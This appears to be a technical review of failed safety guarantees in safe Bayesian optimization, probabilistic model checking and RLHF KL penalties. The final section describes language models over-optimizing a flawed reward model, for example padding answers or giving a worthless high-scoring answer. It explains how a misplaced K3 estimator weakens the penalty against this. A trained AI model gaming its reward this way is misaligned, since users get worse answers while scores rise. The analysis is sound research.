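The setting may well be unsafe. Adding a bump of height 13.03 at 1.0 to one of height −12.5 at 1.5 gives a function that matches the measured score of 2 at the current setting but scores −1 at 1.5. Its norm is 6.2, well within the limit. Its score stays at or above 0 only up to a setting of 1.33. With the proved β, SafeOpt approves settings up to 1.20, which is cautious but correct. With β = 2, it approves settings up to 1.83. SafeOpt tends to pick settings with wide ranges, so it may well try the edge of the approved region next, where the true score is −2.6.

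The usual argument for β = 2 is that a bell curve has about 95% of its probability within two standard deviations. The argument holds for one setting at one time, if the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. But the guarantee has to cover all settings and trials at once, for a fixed, unknown function.

### What the implementations do

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* lists implementations that set β to 2, 3 or 4. The 2025 follow-up by Fiedler and colleagues, which presents the same results to control engineers, suggests two reasons: the formula in the original SafeOpt proof contains large numerical constants, and an improved version from 2017 includes a quantity that is difficult to compute. The formula above avoids both problems but still requires B.

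Fiedler and colleagues also say that ranges from a computable formula are only slightly wider than the usual heuristic ones. That can be true only for functions with small norms, because the proved β is always larger than the norm bound B. For a function with a norm of 10, the proved ranges are more than five times as wide as those with β = 2.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* uses artificial functions with a known norm to test whether the smaller constant matters. Each function is a random weighted sum of basic functions from the RKHS, rescaled to a norm of 10. The first experiment checks only the ranges, using 100 functions and, for each function, 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 measurements. With β = 2, the true function left its range at one or more inputs in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, larger than the average,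 so the failures were concentrated in some of the functions.

The second experiment runs SafeOpt itself. The table covers 100 functions, with 10,000 runs per function. Where the formula was used, the promised failure rate was at most 1%. "Never started" is the share of runs that could not begin exploring. "Performance" is the final choice's score on a scale from the safety threshold (0%) to the best possible score (100%).

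| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Never started | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, norm guessed as 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula, correct norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, norm guessed as 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Slope limit only | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The 2,862 unsafe runs mentioned earlier came from the worst function for β = 2. According to an appendix in the published version, the researchers selected this function because it had many violations. This is a fair test of the guarantee, which is supposed to hold for every function within the norm limit. The average of 3.95% is more relevant to an engineer estimating the risk on a new machine, though it also depends on how the researchers generated their functions.

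These failures occurred even though SafeOpt had a valid limit on the function's slope, as in the original version. With the correct norm, no runs were unsafe, although the guarantee would have allowed 100 unsafe runs per function. The proved ranges are therefore wider than necessary for these functions, and as a result nearly a third of the runs never started.

A correct formula does not ensure safety if the norm used in it is wrong. With a guessed norm of 2.5, the average failure rate stayed just under 1%, but the guarantee applies to each function separately, and the worst function failed 13 times as often as it allows. In the robot example, the algorithm would approve settings up to 1.70 with the same guess, although the safe limit is 1.33.

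The kernel can be wrong too. When the researchers made the length scale four times too long, about one run in ten was unsafe, even with the correct β formula and norm. (They report 12.57% of all runs and 9.43% for the worst function, which cannot both be right.) Programs often adjust the length scale during tuning, which the proof does not cover.

### Why the constant has worked on real machines

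Practitioners can cite experiments on real hardware. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a quadrotor with β = 2 without failures in their experiments. Others have used SafeOpt or its variants to tune robots, a particle accelerator and deep brain stimulation. Wang, Li and colleagues report tuning their motor safely with a related method, though their theorems assume the proved β and a known norm limit.

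A controller can also score low without crashing. Berkenkamp and colleagues defined safety as a minimum level of performance, reasoning that an unstable controller would usually score much lower. If the engineer sets the threshold well above the level where danger begins, a small violation does no damage.

The real functions may also be smoother than the artificial ones. Without noise, β = 2 is valid for any function with a norm of at most 2. The scale of the kernel also matters, so it is hard to judge whether β = 2 is safe without knowing the kernel. Multiplying the kernel by 25 makes every noise-free error bar five times as wide and the function's norm five times smaller, so β = 2 then gives the same ranges as β = 10 did before. An engineer who starts with wide error bars may therefore get wide enough ranges from a small β.

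Still, a few successful tuning sessions cannot rule out a failure rate like the one in the simulations. If each session had a 3.95% chance of an unsafe trial, a laboratory that ran ten sessions would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no unsafe trials. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* concludes that SafeOpt, as people use it, produces "cautious behavior" but does not ensure hard safety limits. This seems right, and cautious behaviour is often enough when a robot can survive a fall, though not when someone chose SafeOpt because of its proof.

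The guarantee is supposed to apply from the first trial, so any tests an engineer runs to choose a value of β that causes no accidents would themselves need to be safe.

### Finding the norm

The computable formula removes the need for a heuristic β, but it still requires a limit on the RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive one from ordinary engineering knowledge. An engineer may know a motor's maximum current or how quickly a drone responds, but these facts don't translate into an RKHS norm. Guessing a very high limit doesn't solve the problem either, since 68% of runs never started when that was tried.

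Measurements alone cannot give an upper limit on the norm, because many functions fit any finite set of data and the program can calculate only the smallest norm among them. In the robot example, the smallest norm of any function that fits the single measurement is 2, but the true norm is 6.2.

*PACSBO* (2024) and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimate the norm during tuning. The later method generates many random functions that fit the data, calculates their norms, discards some of the largest and uses the largest that remains as the limit. The 2025 paper proves that this limit is high enough with a chosen probability, and that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. It also reports a test of the algorithm on a real inverted pendulum.

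Their proof adds the assumption that the true function's norm and the random functions' norms are independent draws from the same distribution. Nothing about a particular machine ensures this. The user also chooses the range from which the program draws the random bump heights, and if that range is too narrow, the random functions may all be smoother than the real one. The method replaces a guess about the norm with a guess about how to generate similar functions. The second guess may be easier to make, since the user can plot the random functions, but it is no easier to verify.

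*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) offers a more rigorous estimate. As measurements become denser, the smallest norm of any function that fits them rises toward the true norm. For certain kernels and sufficiently smooth functions, theory describes how fast it rises, so one can fit a curve to the rising values and extrapolate. However, the method requires noise-free measurements that are safe to take. This suits an engineer who wants a fast approximation of a slow controller and can compute its output for any input, but not one tuning a physical machine. Wenzel and colleagues also exclude the squared exponential kernel, because the theory they rely on is less developed for it.

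*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) relaxes a different condition. It allows any noise the user can sample from, but still assumes a known norm.

### A limit on slope

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO, which removes the norm from the safety check. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant L if its value never changes by more than L times the distance between two settings. Suppose the noise is never larger than E. After measuring a score y at one setting, LoSBO approves another setting at distance d if

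$$y - E - L\,d \ge h,$$

where h is the safety threshold. The proof takes one line. The true score at the tried setting is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most Ld on the way to the new one. This guarantee has no failure probability, and it holds whatever β or kernel the program uses. The Gaussian process only helps to choose among approved settings, so engineers can tune β freely.

In the robot example, the function's steepest slope is about 6.2. With a slope limit of L = 8, LoSBO approves settings up to 1.25, all of them safe. With L = 3, it approves settings up to 1.67, many of them unsafe, so a wrong slope limit is as dangerous as a wrong norm.

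LoSBO therefore replaces the norm limit with a slope limit, which is a weaker assumption and easier to check. For the kernels in common use, a norm limit implies a slope limit, but not the reverse. Engineers can sometimes derive a slope limit from physics or a detailed simulation, and they already use such limits in other methods. However, LoSBO's assumption about noise is stricter, because bell-curve noise has no maximum and no value of E covers it completely.

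LoSBO performed best in the table, and almost none of its runs failed to start. But the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do with an unknown machine. An engineer would probably need a larger safety margin and would explore more slowly. No LoSBO run could have been unsafe, because L and E were valid by construction. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search eventually finds the best setting it can safely reach.

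### Allowing some unsafe trials

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* makes no assumption about the shape of the safety function. The user chooses an acceptable share of unsafe trials, and the paper's method, SAFE-BOCP, adjusts β using a running tally that rises after each unsafe trial and falls slightly after each safe one. A higher tally means a larger β. Once the tally reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the program returns to the settings known to be safe at the start.

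This feedback keeps the share of unsafe trials below the target for any safety function, if the program can measure safety without noise. With noisy measurements, the limit holds with a chosen probability, and the user must know a bound on how often large errors occur.

SAFE-BOCP removes the norm assumption by weakening the guarantee. Its target rate of unsafe trials must be above zero, so a target of 5% over 100 trials permits five unsafe ones, and the guarantee doesn't limit how bad each one is. A company may accept a few failed trials if each wastes only a little time or money, but with a drone, the first failure could destroy it.

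## Value iteration: a stopping rule that certifies wrong probabilities

SafeOpt has to learn which settings are safe by trying them. An engineer who already has a model of the machine can instead calculate the risk of an action before the agent takes it. If the model is a Markov decision process with known probabilities, a probabilistic model checker can do the calculation. The standard algorithm in these tools, value iteration, provably converges to the right answer if it runs forever. Programs have to stop it at some point, and with the usual stopping rule they can report a risk of almost zero when the true risk is one half.

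### Shields

Some learning agents depend on these numbers directly. A *shield* blocks an agent's action if its risk under the model is too high. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) used probabilistic model checking to calculate this risk during training. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model checker PRISM computes the highest probability of staying safe for the next h steps after each action. The shield allows an action if this probability is at least 1 − θ, where θ is the acceptable risk. If no action qualifies, it allows only those nearly as safe as the safest one. The shield in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) always compares actions with each other and blocks any whose safety probability is too far below the highest.

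### Value iteration and its stopping rule

Linear programming can solve these problems exactly in theory, but *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that it often performs poorly on systems with more than a few thousand states. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) says that most tools use value iteration because it is fast and handles large models.

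Value iteration starts by giving every failure state a value of 1 and every other state a value of 0. In each round, it replaces a state's value with the average value of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

$$v_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_n(s').$$

Taking the maximum over actions gives the worst-case risk, while taking the minimum gives the risk when the agent acts as safely as possible, which is what a shield needs. After n rounds, the value of a state is the probability of failure within n steps, which rises toward the probability of ever failing as n grows.

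A shield that looks h steps ahead needs exactly h rounds of value iteration, so it needs no stopping rule. But *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes model checking over infinite horizons, where the program has to stop before the values reach their limit. The usual rule is to stop once no value has changed by more than a small tolerance, often 10⁻⁶, since the previous round.

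Suppose the delivery robot is stuck on a ledge. At each step it stays there with probability 1 − p, and otherwise it either falls or rolls to safety, with equal chance. The true probability of falling is 0.5, whatever p is. The value after n rounds is

$$v_n = \tfrac12\bigl(1-(1-p)^n\bigr).$$

With p = 10⁻⁶, the first round raises the value from 0 to 5 × 10⁻⁷. This change is smaller than 10⁻⁶, so the program stops and reports 5 × 10⁻⁷, a millionth of the true risk. If an engineer used this result to check whether the risk was below one in 100,000, the check would wrongly pass.

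Some tools use a relative tolerance, which compares the change with the value. This works better, but the answer can still be far off. With p = 10⁻⁶, the program runs for about 690,000 rounds and returns 0.25. With p = 10⁻⁹, it runs for about a million rounds and returns 0.0005.

The rule fails because the value can change very little in one step while it is still far from correct. On the ledge, the remaining error is always the latest change multiplied by (1 − p)/p, which is almost a million when p = 10⁻⁶. Reinforcement learning programs usually avoid this problem because they discount future rewards. With γ = 0.99, the remaining error is at most 99 times the latest change, so a programmer can choose a tolerance that keeps the error acceptably small. Failure probabilities are calculated without discounting, and *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* gives this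 as the reason that verification needs more complicated stopping rules.

Stopping early also produces an error in the unsafe direction. The values start at 0 and only rise, so the tool always understates the risk of failure. If it were computing the probability of success, the same error would make its estimate too cautious.

Suppose the robot can choose between the ledge and a ramp. On the ramp, it falls with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays safe permanently. With an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶, value iteration computes a fall probability of 0.0000005 for the ledge and 0.01 for the ramp. A shield that uses these values to block any action more than 0.005 riskier than the safest one would block the ramp and leave only the ledge, where the robot actually falls half the time.

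A shorter horizon would not fix this. The true risk of falling from the ledge within 100 steps is only 0.00005, so a shield with h = 100 would also favor the ledge. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* acknowledges that its shield ignores risk accumulated before the current state. Such a shield would pass the next 100 steps at every check until the robot fell or escaped.

### Wrong answers from real tools

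Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, point out that PRISM stopped when two successive values were close, "providing no guarantee on the final result". They had first raised the problem in 2014, with an artificial example. *Optimistic Value Iteration* reports that value iteration comes within its tolerance on most case studies, which helps explain why the problem took so long to attract attention. But it also notes that later work found errors on standard benchmarks and real case studies too.

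Even small models can produce wrong results. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and another leading tool, Storm, on a small model with a true answer of 0.75. With an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, which is closer, but the error is still much larger than the tolerance.

A relative tolerance also fails on a model from Hartmanns and colleagues. The agent starts between two chains of states, one leading to a target and the other to a dead end. In each state it can try to step forward, which works half the time and otherwise sends it back to the start, or it can jump to one of the two ends at random. Always jumping reaches the target with probability 0.5. Stepping forward in almost every state raises the probability to 2/3, but in value iteration this advantage spreads back from the target by only one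 state per round and halves each time. With chains of 20 states, the changes become smaller than the tolerance before they noticeably affect the value at the start. Storm and a third tool, mcsta, both reported 0.500.

Other algorithms also have this problem. *Policy iteration* alternates between calculating the value of a policy and improving it, and is exact in theory. Hartmanns and colleagues prove that if the calculation in each round is accurate only to within ε, the final answer can be wrong by much more than ε. A small error can hide a better action and make the algorithm stop too soon. In their example, it returns a policy worth 0.1 when the best one is worth 0.5. Linear programming software also failed on the two-chain model. The longest chain length with correct answers ranged from 18 to 34, depending on the program.

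### Bounds from both sides

Haddad and Monmege's *interval iteration* runs value iteration twice. One run starts from 0 and rises, and the other starts from 1 and falls, so the true value is always between them. The program stops when the gap is less than twice the tolerance and reports the midpoint. On the ledge with p = 10⁻⁶, the first round gives a lower bound of 0.0000005 and an upper bound of 0.9999995, so the program continues. It needs about 13 million rounds to reach a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

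The upper run can get stuck if the agent can stay somewhere forever. Suppose the robot can wait in a room indefinitely or leave by a door that leads to failure 40% of the time. The highest possible failure probability is 0.4. But the room's upper value starts at 1, and waiting leads back to the same room, so the maximum over actions stays 1 every round.

Haddad and Monmege therefore simplify the model first. They find its *end components*, sets of states in which the agent can remain forever. When computing the highest failure probability, they merge each set into a single state and, if the agent can leave it, remove the option of staying. When computing the lowest, they treat every set except the failure state as safe, because an agent that stays there never fails.

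They then prove that the gap is at most (1 − η^I)ⁿ after nI rounds, where η is the smallest nonzero probability in the model and I is a number of steps within which the agent has some chance of reaching a final state, whatever it does. The bound is extremely loose for many models. With η = 0.1 and I = 20, it guarantees a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ only after more than 10²² rounds. The looseness doesn't affect safety, because the program can compute the actual gap and stop as soon as it is small enough.

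Quatmann and Katoen's *sound value iteration* gets its upper bound differently. For each state, it tracks the probability a of having failed within k steps and the probability b of still being undecided after k steps. Let u be the highest true failure probability of any undecided state. For the state with that probability, u is at most a + bu, so u is at most a/(1 − b). Because that state is unknown, the algorithm uses the largest value of a/(1 − b) among the undecided states as an upper bound on u. Similarly, the smallest value is a lower bound on the lowest true failure probability of any undecided state.

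After one step on the ledge, a is p/2 and b is 1 − p, so the ratio is exactly one half. The upper and lower bounds are equal because there is only one undecided state. Sound value iteration therefore finds the answer in one round, while interval iteration needs 13 million. Most models have many undecided states with different ratios, and Quatmann and Katoen report an average speed-up of about 20% on their benchmarks.

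*Optimistic value iteration* first runs ordinary value iteration with the usual stopping rule. It then guesses an upper bound by adding the tolerance to every value, and applies one more round of value iteration to the guess. If no value rises, the guess is a true upper bound by Park induction. Otherwise, the program may test the guess for a few more rounds. If the guess fails, the program returns to ordinary value iteration with a smaller tolerance.

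On the ledge, a guess below 0.5 rises in the next round and a guess above 0.5 falls. The first guess, 0.0000015, therefore fails, and no guess can succeed until the gap between the lower value and 0.5 is within the tolerance. In other models a correct upper bound may never pass the test, so the algorithm might run forever. It finished on all 94 benchmark problems in the original paper, usually taking less than 1.5 times as long as plain value iteration. In many of the cases where it took much longer, plain value iteration had returned a wrong answer.

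Hartmanns and colleagues later compared all of these methods on 80 benchmark problems, 71 of which had a known answer. They counted a result as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1%, a thousand times the tolerance they had set for plain value iteration.

| Method | Wrong results in Storm | Wrong results in mcsta |
|---|---|---|
| Plain value iteration | 5 | 7 |
| Interval iteration | 0 | 12 |
| Sound value iteration | 0 | 13 |
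| Optimistic value iteration | 0 | 2 |

In mcsta, two of the three methods with a proof made more errors than the one without. Storm's versions made none, so the fault is probably in mcsta's code rather than in the theorems. Hartmanns and colleagues suspect that bugs in the code for merging end components are at least partly responsible. Storm has also had a bug in its optimistic value iteration, which version 1.8.0 fixed, according to its *Releases* page.

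### Rounding

The proofs for all three repairs assume exact arithmetic, but programs normally use 64-bit floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. Rounding can push a lower bound above the true value or an upper bound below it. In Hartmanns's small model, where the true value is just above one half, both bounds can round to 0.5, which leaves the true value outside the interval.

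That error matters only to someone asking whether the probability exceeds one half. Errors can be larger when a model contains very small probabilities. On the ledge with p = 10⁻¹⁶, the program has to store 1 − p, and the nearest 64-bit number is about 1 − 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶. The stored probability of staying is therefore slightly too low, while the probability of falling is unchanged. Even without further rounding errors, both bounds would move toward 0.45 instead of 0.5. The result would again understate the risk, this time despite coming from a method with a proof. Few models are likely to contain a probability this small, however.

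Hartmanns's remedy was *directed rounding*. Modern processors can round results down or up on request. The program rounds down when calculating the lower bound and up for the upper bound, so rounding can only widen the interval. On the ledge with p = 10⁻¹⁶, the upper calculation rounds up the probability of staying to 1, so the upper bound never falls. The interval stays wide, which makes it obvious that the program can't give a precise answer.

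Using exact fractions would avoid rounding. But in the 80-problem comparison, an exact version of value iteration solved only 25 in the time allowed, while Storm's interval and optimistic versions each solved 77.

### A machine-checked implementation

Directed rounding does not prevent mistakes in the proof or the code. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) give an example of each in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*. The published pseudocode for sound value iteration has a subtle omission that affects only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark collection. mcsta's version of interval iteration for expected rewards, such as the average time to finish a task, fails to converge on some inputs. Hartmanns, a co-author of the paper, helped create mcsta.

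Kohlen and colleagues wrote a new version of interval iteration for probabilities and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. They went from the mathematics to the code in three stages.

1. With real numbers, the lower and upper values bound the true probability after every round, and they converge once the end components have been merged.
2. The bounds remain valid when floating-point numbers with directed rounding replace the real numbers.
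3. A program in LLVM, a low-level language that compilers turn into machine instructions, carries out this calculation on the arrays that mcsta uses to store its models.

The final theorem combines these stages. If the input is a valid model in the required form, the LLVM program returns correct lower and upper bounds for every state.

The theorem holds no matter when the program stops, because both bounds are valid after every round. Kohlen and colleagues could therefore let the stopping test return any answer in their proof. A bad stopping rule could waste time or leave the interval too wide, but the bounds would still be correct.

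They did not prove that the floating-point version converges, and it sometimes can't, as the ledge with p = 10⁻¹⁶ shows. Instead, they tested convergence on 49 benchmark problems with between one million and 100 million states, and the gap fell below 10⁻⁶ on all of them.

The verified program was also about as fast as two unverified versions of interval iteration in mcsta, one with ordinary rounding and one with directed rounding. It used about 20% more memory than the version with ordinary rounding. Earlier verified programs for Markov decision processes, which used exact arithmetic, were much slower.

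The user still has to trust the unverified code that reads the model, the short piece of code that converts its probabilities to floating-point numbers, and the compiler and processor. The most important gap is the code that merges end components, which is not yet verified, although Kohlen and colleagues proved that the merging is mathematically correct and mcsta already had verified code for finding the components. Hartmanns and colleagues suspected this step of causing wrong answers in mcsta. If the merging produces the wrong model, the verified program will return bounds that are correct for that model but may be wrong for the user's.

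### Current defaults

Plain value iteration is still PRISM's default method for Markov decision processes, with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶, according to its *Solution methods and options* page as of December 2026. Users have to select interval iteration themselves.

PRISM also stops with an error after 10,000 rounds, which provides some accidental protection. On the ledge with p = 10⁻⁹, the user would see an error instead of 0.0005, unless they had raised the limit. With the default settings, no value of p on the ledge would produce an answer wrong by more than about 0.15%. But the limit would not help with the two-chain model, where the changes fall below the tolerance after about 20 rounds.

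Storm also uses a form of value iteration by default, according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*. For numerical problems, Storm's *Troubleshooting* page recommends a smaller tolerance or, preferably, exact arithmetic, which it warns can be much slower. A smaller tolerance helps but doesn't guarantee an accurate result. On the ledge with p = 10⁻⁶, an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸ gives 0.49.

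Speed is no longer a strong reason to keep the old stopping rule as the default. *Optimistic Value Iteration* argued in 2019 that tools had "no more excuse" for not at least trying to produce sound results, because its method was easy to add to existing programs and usually added little running time. In the later comparison, plain value iteration was the fastest method, but Storm solved 77 of the 80 problems with the optimistic version and only 74 correctly with the plain one.

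## The KL penalty in language model training: code that optimizes a different penalty

Some programs that train language models follow the gradient of the wrong objective because they incorrectly implement the KL penalty, which is meant to stop the model from exploiting flaws in its reward. Unlike value iteration with a bad stopping rule, these programs would not reach the right answer however long they ran.

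### What the penalty is for

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward for the finished answer comes from the *reward model*, the network that predicts people's judgments. For mathematics and programming, a program often checks the answer instead.

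A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those in its training data. If it slightly favours long answers, for example, the policy may learn to pad everything it writes. The score then keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called *over-optimization*. The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, typically a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage of training. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the aim is to let the policy move far enough to improve its behaviour, but not so far that training pushes the reward model "outside its reliable domain".

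The objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where R is the reward, π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over answers that the *policy* gives. TRPO's limit applies to the distance from the previous policy, so small steps can add up to a large change. This penalty measures the distance from the same reference model throughout training.

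The best policy for this objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this guarantees that no type of answer can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. With β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so something the reference model does once in a million answers could rise to at most 2.2% of answers. With β = 0.001, the factor is e^1000, which is too large to limit any behaviour a developer would worry about. Both bounds assume that training finds the best policy for exactly this objective.

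### Measuring the penalty from samples

Calculating the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible answer, so programs estimate it from the tokens that the policy happened to pick. Let r be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. (The ratio in PPO compares the new and old policies instead.) Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explained how to estimate the divergence with less noise, and two of the estimators in common use are

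$$K_1 = -\ln r, \qquad K_3 = r - 1 - \ln r.$$

Both are *unbiased*, meaning their average over many tokens sampled from the policy equals the true divergence. K1 follows directly from the definition of the divergence. K3 adds r − 1, which averages to zero and cancels most of the noise when the two models are similar.

Suppose there are only two tokens. The policy assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference model assigns 0.5 to each. The true divergence is 0.020. K1 gives 0.182 for the first token and −0.223 for the second, while K3 gives 0.016 and 0.027. K3 is clearly better for estimating the divergence from a few samples. But training requires the gradient of the divergence, and a good estimate of the divergence can still have a useless gradient.

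### Two places to put the estimate

A program can put the estimate *in the reward* by subtracting β times the estimate and treating the result as a fixed number. Training then makes tokens with a higher net reward more likely. PPO for language models traditionally uses K1 this way.

The program can also put the estimate *in the loss*, the quantity that the training software minimizes, so that the software differentiates the estimator's formula directly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses K3 this way. GRPO is a variant of PPO that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need a value network.

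Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain why the placement matters. The divergence is the average of an estimator k over tokens that the policy picks. Changing the policy therefore has two effects on it. It changes how often each token comes up, and it changes the value of k for each token. By the product rule,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\ln\pi] + \mathbb{E}[\nabla k].$$

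Putting k in the reward gives only the first term of the gradient, and putting it in the loss gives only the second. Because k is unbiased, the two terms add up to the correct gradient, but unbiasedness doesn't guarantee that either term is correct by itself.

The four combinations give very different gradients in a small example. The policy now picks the two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference model still picks each half the time. The policy computes its probabilities from one adjustable score per token, called a *logit*. Raising the first token's logit changes ln π by 0.1 per unit for the first token and by −0.9 for the second. The table shows the gradient with respect to that logit. A positive gradient makes the program lower the logit, which moves the policy back toward the reference model.

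| Setting | If the first token comes up | If the second comes up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | 0.059 | 1.448 | 0.198 |
| K1 in loss | 0.100 | −0.900 | 0 |
| K3 in loss | 0.044 | 3.600 | 0.400 |
| K3 in reward | 0.014 | −2.152 | −0.202 |

The correct gradient is 0.198, so only K1 in the reward is right.

When K1 is in the loss, the software differentiates −ln r. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they drop out and leave only ∇ln π. This gradient always averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise to the updates.

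With K3 in the reward, the policy moves *away* from the reference model. K3 is never negative, and it is 0.14 for the first token and 2.39 for the second. It therefore penalizes the second token more, although the policy already picks that token too rarely. K1 correctly lowers the first token's reward by 0.59 and raises the second's by 1.61.

With K3 in the loss, the policy moves in the right direction, but the average gradient, 0.400, is that of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). Tang and Munos call this effect "incidental" because it comes entirely from the r − 1 term, which was included to reduce noise.

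Adding K3 to both the reward and the loss gives 0.400 − 0.202 = 0.198, which matches the product rule. Another estimator, K2 = ½(ln r)², gives a biased estimate of the KL penalty but exactly the right gradient when used in the loss.

### What the reversed penalty permits

K3 in the loss can be far weaker than the intended penalty against the behaviour that penalty is meant to prevent, even though it pulls twice as hard in the example.

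Suppose the reference model gives a certain worthless answer one time in a million, and a flawed reward model scores that answer 1 and every other answer 0. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives the worthless answer about 2.2% of the time under the intended objective and 90% of the time under the reversed penalty.

The intended divergence averages over the policy's answers, so it heavily penalizes a policy that often gives an answer the reference model almost never gives. The reversed divergence averages over the reference model's answers. It penalizes the policy for rarely giving the answers the reference model usually gives, and the rarity of the new answer hardly affects it. Even if the reference model gave the worthless answer a thousand times less often, the reversed penalty would still allow the policy to give it 90% of the time. The bound of e^(1/β) therefore doesn't hold when K3 is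 used in the loss, even if training finds the best policy.

*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in terms of individual updates. The correct penalty multiplies each token's gradient by −ln r, while K3 in the loss multiplies it by 1 − r. As the policy's probability for a token rises further above the reference model's, −ln r keeps growing, but 1 − r never exceeds 1. If the policy gave the worthless answer, treated as a single token, a probability of 90%, the correct multiplier would be 13.7.

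In the opposite case, K3's multiplier is far too large in magnitude. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the reference model gives it 0.5, then r is 5,000, and K3's multiplier is −4,999 instead of the correct −8.5. The policy rarely picks such a token, but when it does, a single update can be enormous.

### Training with each setting

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested all four settings by training two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,500 mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers. They used four values of β from 0.05 to 1 and generated fresh answers from the current policy for every update.

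- With K1 in the reward, training was stable.
- With K1 in the loss, training was unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. The stable Qwen runs performed about as well as runs without a penalty, which is what a gradient that averages to zero should produce.
- With K3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every value of β.
- With K3 in the loss, training was stable.

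They then compared the two stable settings, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, at β = 0.05, using two sets of mathematics problems and three sets of university science questions that were unlike the training data. K1 in the reward did better on every test. Its relative gains were 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on science for Qwen, and 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on science for Llama. In a shorter experiment on Qwen, using either estimator in both the reward and the loss also beat K3 in the loss alone.

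The collapse of K3 in the reward is the clearest result, and it matches the sign of the gradient in the two-token example. The reason K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss is less clear, because the two settings differ in more than the direction of the divergence. A penalty in the loss treats each token separately. If the first token of an answer leads to text that the reference model would rarely generate, the penalty applies to the later tokens but not to the first. Putting the penalty in the reward can penalize the first token for everything that follows. Shah and colleagues left out K2, which would have helped to separate the two explanations, because K2 in the loss has the right direction for each token but also ignores later tokens.

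The same β can also pull the policy more strongly toward the reference model in one setting than in another, as the two-token example shows. Lower values of β gave better scores in both settings, so some of K1's advantage may come from a weaker pull. Shah and colleagues measured how the trained policies differed from the reference model and concluded that these differences did not explain the gap in scores.

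Tang and Munos found much less difference in a similar experiment. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, and using K3 in the loss gave about the same reward for a given divergence as the correct gradient. They suggest this is because the policy stayed close to the reference model, where the divergence is nearly the same in both directions. When they trained a small model to imitate a very different, larger one, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but K3 in the loss made little progress. The two gradients therefore differ most when the policy has moved far from the reference model, which is also when a penalty against over-optimization matters most.

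None of these experiments directly tested whether the penalty serves its safety purpose. Their rewards came from a program that checks mathematical answers, which is much harder to fool than a reward model, so there was little over-optimization to prevent. The results show which settings make training stable and accurate, but the evidence about the danger of a flawed reward comes from the mathematics of the reversed divergence.

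### Limits on both stable settings

Training with K3 in the loss can be unstable. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports severe instability and sudden gradient spikes when using K3 to train diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. The paper's method computes r for a whole answer, so small differences between the models can multiply into extreme values. The paper reports stable training with K2 in the loss.

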